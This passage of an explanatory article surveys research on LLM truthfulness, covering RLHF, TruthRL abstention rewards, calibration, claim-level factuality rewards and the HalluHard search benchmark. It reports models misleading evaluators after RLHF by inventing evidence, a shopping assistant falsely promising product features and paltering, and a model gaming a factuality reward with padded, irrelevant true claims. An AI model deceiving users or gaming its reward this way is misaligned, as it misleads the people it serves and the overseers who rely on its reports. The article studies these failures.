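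| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Share of human judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

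The models' accuracy barely increased, so it explains little of the rise in approval. (The last column covers only cases where the outputs from before and after RLHF were both wrong, so differences in accuracy don't affect it.) With the first reward model, the readers' error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

The readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after it, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. During RLHF, the question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, which forced the students to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests.

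Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is close to the comparison that would best support training aimed at truth, since it keeps the training method fixed and changes the reward. However, the study used small models and two narrow tasks, and people might rate other kinds of answers more reliably.

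### Telling shoppers what they want to hear

In Wen's experiment, some of the errors could have come from a model that didn't know the answer. *Machine Bullshit* tested models that had the relevant information in the prompt. The model acted as a shopping assistant, and the user wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only its price. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unspecified. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

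| Private information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The share of replies that matched the private information fell from 71% to 44%, averaged over the three conditions. In the main shopping test, however, the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. A shopper who can't see the feature has little reason to rate a false promise lower.

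The researchers wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability p that it gave to a statement as its belief. They then recorded what it told the user as y, with 1 for a claim that the statement was true and 0 for a claim that it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

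where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score 0, the same as an honest one, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The multiple-choice answers suggested that the model still represented the facts but reported them less faithfully. The index may overstate the change, because when a model answers yes to almost every question, its claims vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

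RLHF also increased paltering, such as mentioning an investment fund's strong returns while leaving out its high risks. In the shopping test, paltering became more common, and each instance harmed the shopper's outcome nearly twice as much as before RLHF. On two other sets of prompts, RLHF increased the four types of bullshit measured by only about 4 to 10%, so the large effects in the shopping test probably depend on the user being unable to check the model's claims.

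### What happens to confidence

Preference training can also make a model's confidence less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a loss of calibration in GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this loss as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

The formula for the best possible result of RLHF suggests why. Suppose a pretrained model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, matching how often each is right. If 60% of raters also prefer the likelier answer, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.2, RLHF raises its probability to 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. That change would raise the model's expected cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimizes.

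*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning, both trained with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the model trained with DPO had the worst calibration among the four methods compared.

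Developers may be able to repair much of this damage without reference answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) found an average gap of 21.2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adjusting GPT-4o's confidence using Gemma 3, a much smaller pretrained model from Google, cut the gap to 7.0 points.

Studies disagree on whether post-training harms calibration. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions at every size tested. Training that doesn't rely on human ratings can also harm calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that rewarding models for verified answers to mathematical problems made them more overconfident.

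Reward models may add another bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models often gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they were correct, and so trained language models to be overconfident. Such a bias would make answer B in the bridge example more likely to win even if the raters were neutral about tone.

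### Is the rating procedure at fault?

A defender of RLHF can reply that raters in these studies were hurried or lacked information, and that better conditions would fix the problem. Wen's reading task partly supports this reply. Its answer key comes from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. The paid readers also had the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read carefully in three minutes. Their high error rate therefore doesn't show that people can't judge such questions.

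More time alone may not be enough. One of Wen's two reward models for reading questions was trained on verdicts from people who also had no time limit, yet RLHF with that model barely improved accuracy.

Letting raters see the consequences of an answer appears to help. *RLHS* (2025) tested a method in which raters learn what would probably happen if the user followed the advice, and then rate it. If the advice is about shopping, for example, a rater might learn that the product lacks the promised feature. In simulations and experiments with people, users got better outcomes than with immediate feedback, and satisfaction remained high. The method depends on predicting the consequences correctly in simulation, which is easier for a shopping decision than for a complicated chain of events.

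There is less evidence about how expertise or help from AI affects raters' judgments. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability. They mention several ways AI could help raters, including written critiques, generated tests and debates between models, but note that most studies had not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* recommends trained and paid annotators, or several annotators per answer, as a possible partial remedy.

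Another option is to keep preference training but correct the preferences. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, labelled each answer as factual or not. If raters had chosen a non-factual answer over a factual one, the researchers made the factual answer the preferred one. They also gave more weight to pairs in which only one answer was factual, then trained with a version of DPO. Across seven open models, this produced fewer hallucinations than ordinary DPO. For Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate fell from 0.424 to 0.084.

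*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) used preference training to improve calibration. The preferred answers stated more confidence in correct claims and less in incorrect ones, so a model could lower its loss by matching its confidence to its accuracy. In both studies the comparisons depended on whether statements were true, so the training was aimed at truth even though the method was designed for human preferences.

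Ordinary human preferences can also train a model towards truth when raters can recognise the true answer and choose it more often than a more attractive false one. That would explain why InstructGPT invented less in summaries while the shopping assistant made more false promises. A developer can test this by giving raters questions with known answers and measuring how often they choose the wrong one. The developer has to repeat the test during training, because raters in Wen's experiment accepted fewer than half of the wrong outputs before RLHF but about two thirds of the wrong outputs on the reading task afterwards.

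## TruthRL: rewarding correct answers and allowing "I don't know"

If raters reward errors they fail to notice, a developer can base the reward on reference answers instead. The reward then depends on truth, but the developer still has to decide how to reward "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with several rewards. Their results separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from the effect of no longer counting an abstention as an error.

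### How the reward works

TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues compare this with a right-or-wrong reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

Both rewards go into the same training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

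advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As in RLHF, another term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose the model answers a question four times: once correctly, once with "I don't know" and twice wrongly. The mean reward is −0.25 under TruthRL and −0.5 under the right-or-wrong reward.

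| Answer | TruthRL reward | Advantage | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +1 | 1.51 | +1 | 1.73 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages the abstention exactly as much as the errors. TruthRL encourages it slightly, and encourages the correct answer much more.

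The difference matters most for questions the model can't answer. If a group contains one abstention and three wrong answers, the right-or-wrong reward is −1 for all four, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. TruthRL gives the abstention an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so the model learns to abstain.

An abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the group has more wrong answers than correct ones. TruthRL therefore favours answering only if the model's answers are right more than half the time, which is also the threshold on a test that deducts 1 point per error. Nobody has to identify in advance which questions the model can answer, because its own attempts during training show this.

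### Fewer errors without more knowledge

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages for each one. They tested them on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table shows averages over all four sets for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B when it answered without documents. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Correct when it answers |
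| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

TruthRL removed about three fifths of the errors, but the share of correct answers fell by one percentage point. Errors fell because the model learned to abstain on questions it would mostly have got wrong, not because it learned more facts.

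The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but this isn't good evidence of new knowledge either. The model trained with that reward answered the 15% of questions that the original model had declined to answer. If it got about three in ten of those right, they would account for the whole gain.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy and increased its errors. It trains the model to reproduce reference answers, even to questions the model has no information about. Wei and colleagues think this probably encourages it to generate content beyond its knowledge.

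R-Tuning is an earlier method that tries to avoid this problem. The TruthRL paper tested a version that sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, changed the reference answer to "I don't know" before fine-tuning. The resulting model abstained almost as often as the TruthRL model, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than the original model's. On a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained on 91%, although the original model had solved 83%. The TruthRL model solved 85% and abstained on 3%.

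TruthRL can also make a model too cautious. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B answered without documents, TruthRL cut its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, the model lost more than half of its few correct answers.

The RLHF models started from the same pretrained and post-trained models as the others, so comparing them is close to the best test of whether a model needs a truth-directed objective. With and without documents, both Llama and Qwen were 6 to 16 points more accurate when trained with the right-or-wrong reward than with RLHF. TruthRL made far fewer errors than RLHF in all four comparisons, but it was more accurate only with Llama. Rewarding truth therefore helped in every case, but whether it led to more correct answers or fewer wrong ones depended on how the reward scored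 abstaining.

### When documents are available

With web pages in the prompt, TruthRL did raise accuracy. Llama's share of correct answers on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and its share of wrong ones fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. The model also became more accurate on the other three sets, whose questions it hadn't trained on. This suggests it got better at finding answers in documents, which would not require new facts in its parameters.

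The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy on CRAG further, to 60.3%, but left the error rate at 39.5%. TruthRL also raised accuracy much less for Qwen2.5-7B, from 49.0% to 50.4% on CRAG, and the model's average accuracy over the four sets fell slightly.

Wei and colleagues looked separately at difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% of these and gave wrong answers to the rest. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning or the right-or-wrong reward were wrong nearly every time.

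### What an abstention should earn

The researchers also trained versions that got −0.5 or +0.5 for abstaining instead of 0. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't affect training. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1 for correct answers, abstentions and errors are therefore equivalent to 1, 0 and −3. A bonus of 0.5 for abstaining thus has the same effect as tripling the penalty for an error. It raises the threshold for answering from 50% to 75%, while a deduction of 0.5 lowers it to 25%.

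These are the results on CRAG with documents. The scores subtract a penalty for each wrong answer from the percentage correct.

| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstains | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-or-wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| −0.5 for abstaining | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 for abstaining (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
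| +0.5 for abstaining | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward strikes the best balance. Their main measure, which they call truthfulness, is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. The neutral reward gives the best result on this measure, but it is also the reward that matches it. With a penalty of 3, the bonus for abstaining gives the best result, and with no penalty the right-or-wrong reward does. The best reward for abstaining therefore depends on how much harm an error does.

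Adding information about what the model knew did not improve TruthRL. In one version, the researchers gave +1 for abstaining on questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This improved results with the right-or-wrong reward but slightly lowered TruthRL's average score. They suggest that a list of such questions made before training goes out of date as the model changes.

The training method also made a large difference. With documents, DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs gave an average score of −10.1, compared with 25.6 for TruthRL. Making new pairs from the partly trained model raised the DPO score to 12.6 after three rounds, but it dropped to −2.0 after the fourth. TruthRL uses GRPO, which has the advantage of always scoring the model's current answers.

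### Who checks the checker

In the main evaluation, another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared each answer with the reference. When Wei and colleagues instead used a simple rule-based checker during training, the model abstained on almost every question. Its error rate fell to 3.6%, but its truthfulness score was −3.6, which means that it gave practically no correct answers.

A likely cause is that simple rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a share f of correct answers. A model that is right with probability q then expects a reward of

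2q(1 − f) − 1

for answering and 0 for abstaining. If f is 20%, answering pays only when q is above 62.5%. If f is 50%, answering never pays, even when the model is certain to be right. A checker that makes many mistakes of this kind can therefore teach a model to hide what it knows.

The main result doesn't depend much on which language model judges the answers. The TruthRL model's error rate on CRAG was 19.4% with Llama as the judge, 20.2% with a Qwen model and 18.2% with Google's Gemma 3. But the judges were told to treat the reference answer as always correct, so their agreement can't reveal errors in the reference answers.

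A correct answer can also rest on weak reasoning. One model was asked how often the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year. It found no mention of a win in its documents and concluded that the number was zero. The judge accepted the answer because it was correct, but the same reasoning would give a wrong answer whenever the documents left out a win.

Some researchers therefore reward the reasoning too. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a method in which a language model checks whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning. The reward from these checks is then combined with one for the final answer. When Wei and colleagues added a reward for useful reasoning to TruthRL, the reasoning score rose from 56.6 to 59.1, but truthfulness fell slightly, from 37.2 to 36.1. Two other ways of combining the rewards improved neither score.

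### Models trained only to be right

Developers commonly train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, by rewarding verified answers to mathematical and programming problems. The right-or-wrong reward is similar, and in Wei's experiments it quickly drove abstentions to nearly zero. Before this training, sampling many answers from the model and taking the most common one reduced errors and led to more abstentions. After it, taking more samples barely reduced errors.

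*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports of the same problem in larger models. It cites the system card for OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, as evidence that reasoning models tend to hallucinate more. It also cites AbstentionBench, which found that fine-tuning for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

o3 is also among the models that Wei's team tested. The published scores imply that it was right on 66.7% of the questions, wrong on 32.7% and abstained on fewer than 1%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released later that year, abstained on about 7%. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained with TruthRL was right on only 50.9%, but wrong on 21.0%. It would outscore o3 if an error cost more than about 1.35 points. These figures can't show that accuracy-only rewards made o3 reluctant to abstain, since its training differed from Llama's in many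 other ways.

The problem also appears in long answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. They checked the claims in each answer against web search results. On average over six benchmarks, the results supported 55.0% of claims from DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% from DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model. The figures were 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. QwQ still made more supported claims per answer than its counterpart, while R1 made fewer.

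They suspect that the developers neglected factuality by focusing on mathematics and code. That is plausible, but the two models in each pair also differed in other parts of their training. Experiments that change only the reward give better evidence that the reward itself matters.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Damani and colleagues ran such an experiment. Their model always answers, but it also states a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

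R = a − (c − a)²,

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c².

The expected reward is highest when c equals q, where it equals q². A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.49 if it states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Because q² increases with q, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

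The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but if it replaced the Brier score, the model could score higher by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions came without the paragraphs needed to answer them. They tested it on that task and six others. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.03 is a gap of three percentage points.

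| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the combined reward was almost perfectly calibrated on its training task and lost less than a point of accuracy. The correctness-only reward also improved calibration on that task, because the model became more accurate while remaining very confident. On the other tasks, the correctness-only model's accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the combined reward rather than the instructions.

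The combined reward still left an average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar tasks. The model's confidence levels for incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements if it always answers. That is true of the model's answers, but a program could hide any answer whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold. The threshold could be 50% for a trivia question and 90% for a drug dose without retraining the model, whereas TruthRL builds one threshold into training. This advantage depends, however, on calibration holding up on new questions, and a 21-point calibration gap would make a 90% threshold hard to rely on.

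### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of facts, and there is usually no single reference answer to compare it with. Automatic evaluators such as FActScore and VeriScore use a language model to split the answer into individual claims, retrieve documents about each claim and decide whether the documents support it. The answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported.

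FactTune (2023), an early training method of this type, used such scores to steer a model towards its more factual answers. Like some other methods, it learned from a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. Scoring new answers throughout training was too slow, since VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reduced this to under five seconds, mainly by checking claims in parallel.

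They then found that models could exploit the score. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored highly for precision and detail but contained almost no information about Wildes.

To prevent this, they designed a reward with three parts:

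F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · [better than the original model's answer],

where F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. The last part is 1 if a language model prefers the new answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. These are average results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate model, GPT-4o, judging which answers were better:

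| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest share of supported claims but the least useful answers, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. For their main model, the researchers rewarded precision and relevance without explicitly rewarding detail. Compared with the original model, it made about half as many unsupported claims and slightly more supported ones.

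Automatic systems both assigned the rewards and evaluated the results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that the trained model just learned one checker's quirks. But both stages used versions of VeriScore, and because of the cost, no people checked the answers.

### One error spoils the answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. A long answer with one error therefore gets the same reward as a long answer with twenty, and adding irrelevant facts can't make up for a mistake.

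For the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. It left the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, almost unchanged, at 53.9 compared with 54.7 before training. Training with a claim-by-claim VeriScore reward reduced incorrect claims to a similar 40.6%, but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 42.2. A reward based on a language model's rating of overall quality raised the share of incorrect claims to 65.4%. Meta's full method would compare better than the VeriScore reward alone, because it includes a relevance check to protect helpfulness.

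The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The shorter biographies mainly left out false information.

On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell by only about two points. When the researchers made both versions answer every question, the original got 20.2% right and the trained one 20.6%. This is clearer evidence than Wei's that such training leaves a model's knowledge intact and changes when it answers.

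Unlike TruthRL's reward, this one scores an abstention as highly as a correct answer, so a model could get the maximum reward by abstaining on everything. The penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour has to prevent this. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a weak penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, which seldom contradicted anything. They needed a stronger penalty to stop this, and they also ended training early if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

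### Rewarding what the model leaves out

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, directly reward a model for including facts it knows, which none of these penalties does. They sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims form a checklist of facts the model can produce. During training, the reward rises when an answer covers more of the checklist and falls when it contradicts it. A second network, trained on the checked claims, estimates whether everything else in the answer is true.

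They tested different combinations on Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a benchmark of long answers about Wikipedia topics, and its recall score measures how much relevant correct information an answer includes.

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 |
| Truth estimate only | 0.724 | 0.369 |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 |

The truth estimate alone made the model far more precise, but the model left out much of what it could have said correctly. The checklist alone slightly increased coverage but did not improve precision. With both, the model became more precise without losing coverage.

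This method is designed to avoid teaching the model new facts. The candidate statements come from pretraining, and the method uses Wikipedia to separate the true ones from the false. This supports the view that a model trained to predict text contains more correct information than it reliably states, but also the view that someone has to supply a standard of truth to get that information out.

### Sources treated as truth

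Li and colleagues acknowledge that a base model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and that training it to stay within that knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. They rely on Wikipedia to correct this, so if Wikipedia contains the same error as the model, that error would end up on the checklist and the model would be rewarded for repeating it.

Rare facts create a different problem, and the checker's mistakes depend on which rule it uses. Suppose a model invents a birthday for somebody whose real birthday appears on none of the retrieved pages. A rule that requires support would penalise both the invented date and the correct one, while the rule that penalises only contradictions would accept both. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this risk by dropping training questions with fewer than three retrieved pages. This makes the reward more reliable, but it also removes some of the obscure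 questions on which a model most needs to learn to abstain.

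## HalluHard: what web search corrects and what it leaves wrong

TruthRL and similar methods mostly taught models to leave out what they didn't know. Retrieval instead gives a model information it lacks, by fetching documents or web pages and adding them to the prompt before or while it answers. For example, a birthday that appeared once or never in the training text may be on a web page the system can open.

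Retrieval changes the text that the model continues without changing its parameters. If the prompt contains an atlas entry for Australia, "Canberra" becomes a very probable next word, so even a model trained purely on prediction can benefit. The benefit depends on the system finding the right page and the model keeping to its content.

### From a question to a citation

Suppose a user in Edinburgh asks a chatbot what a prescription costs. Scotland doesn't charge for prescriptions, while England has a standard charge, from which many patients are exempt. A system with web search takes roughly five steps to answer, and it can make a mistake at each one:

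1. **Query.** The model turns the question into search terms. If it searches for "NHS prescription charge" and leaves out Scotland, most of the results will be about England.
2. **Fetch.** A search engine returns links, and the system downloads some of the pages. The right page may be behind a paywall or in a format the system can't open, and an old page may give a charge that has since changed.
3. **Select.** The model or another program picks the passages to use. It may prefer a careless forum post to an official page, or drop the sentence that limits a rule to England.
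4. **Write.** The model composes an answer with the passages in its prompt. It can still add a detail from its parameters that none of the passages contains.
5. **Cite.** The model attaches a source to each claim, and may link to a real page that doesn't support it.

If each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time and no step repairs an earlier mistake, the whole process succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real systems can do better, because a model that detects poor results can search again.

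In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues combined a language model with a document retriever and called the method retrieval-augmented generation. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT combined search with human ratings, so people's preferences also affected how the model used what it found. Web search is now a standard option in the programming interfaces that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

### Short questions are nearly solved

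Search works very well on short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. That is close to the highest score possible, since about 3% of the benchmark's questions are thought to contain errors. The GPT-5 model that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA got 49% right. The settings differed, but search probably accounts for most of a gap that large.

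Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three leading models of late 2025 on two sets of questions, one they answered from memory and one they answered with search.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two sets contain different questions, so comparing the columns doesn't show how much search helped. But the models' scores were 46 points apart when they answered from memory and only 11 points apart with search, which suggests that search supplies many of the answers that a model lacks or doesn't attempt on its own. Claude's low score from memory may partly reflect caution, as it did on SimpleQA.

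A SimpleQA question has one short answer, so once the system has opened the right page, the model only has to copy a name or a date. Scores like 95.1% on this task make it look plausible that language models no longer hallucinate, as Jensen Huang has claimed, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Fan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the model has to write several paragraphs, support them with sources and then answer further questions.

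### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of commercial legal research tools. The research questions are based on abstracts of scientific papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30. The medical questions draw on published guidelines, such as those of the British health institute NICE.

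A second language model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation, for three turns in all. Except in coding tasks, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source in the text for each factual claim.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three citation-based subjects and sampled five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject and model. Each claim has to pass two tests:

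- **Reference:** the cited work exists, and the details in the citation match it.
- **Content:** the cited work fully supports what the model attributed to it.

A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is

H = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and checked.

This differs from an error rate because it divides by the number of claims instead of the number of questions and ignores abstentions. It also measures whether a source supports each claim, rather than whether the claim is true. A true statement fails if its citation has the wrong year, and a model can pass by faithfully repeating a false statement from a web page. Fan and colleagues designed it this way to separate hallucination from errors in the sources and from searches that return irrelevant documents. The chatbot in Edinburgh could therefore pass by correctly citing the English prescription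 charge.

Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the benchmark instead has a model with web search read the whole answer and look for packages, installation commands or functions that don't exist. If it finds even one, the whole response counts as a hallucination.

### How reliable is the judge?

An automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini checks the citations. For each claim, it searches the web in up to five rounds, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of relevant text to compare with the claim. An older judge, SAFE, reads only short search-engine snippets, so it can miss support deep inside a paper.

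Two postgraduate students manually checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the contents. The table compares three automatic judges with the labels the students settled on.

| Judge | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
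| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a person agreed with HalluHard's judge on 94% of the references and 86% of the contents.

Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one citation because the article ended on page 645 and the model had written 644. It rejected a claim because the cited book did not contain the exact sample questions the model had given as illustrations. It was also sometimes too lenient. It accepted a general rule about puns that the court in a trademark case over the product name "Fish-Fri" had never stated.

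Mistakes in both directions would make the benefit of search look smaller than it is. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 12% of sound claims and wrongly passes 12% of unsound ones. If the true failure rate is t, the measured rate is

0.88t + 0.12(1 − t) = 0.12 + 0.76t.

Fan and colleagues report a measured fall from 83.9% to 29.5% for the content of one model's research answers. The true fall would then be from 95% to 23%, if the judge makes mistakes equally often with and without search. Its error rates might differ, for instance if obscure papers are harder for it to find.

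### Search helps in some subjects more than others

Fan and colleagues compared two leading models with and without search. They left out Google's models with search because the judge could not open the links those models returned.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
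| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The effect of search varied by subject. It cut Claude's hallucination rate by more than 50 percentage points in research and medicine but slightly raised it in coding. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search halved the rate in coding and slightly raised it in law. Both increases could easily be chance, given the number of claims and responses. The averages combine a share of claims in three subjects with a share of whole responses in coding, so Claude's 30.2% average is not the share of its statements that were unsupported.

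In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate depended more on the amount of reasoning than on search. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off, 33.5% at the default setting and 25.7% at the highest. The last figure is about ten points lower than the rate with search at the default setting. But more reasoning did not consistently help. GPT-5.2's rate was lower at the low setting (28.8%) than at the default, and Claude's hardly changed between settings.

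These two models came out in November and December 2025, and newer ones may do better. Without search or reasoning, the average fell from 71.8% with GPT-5 to 58.8% with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

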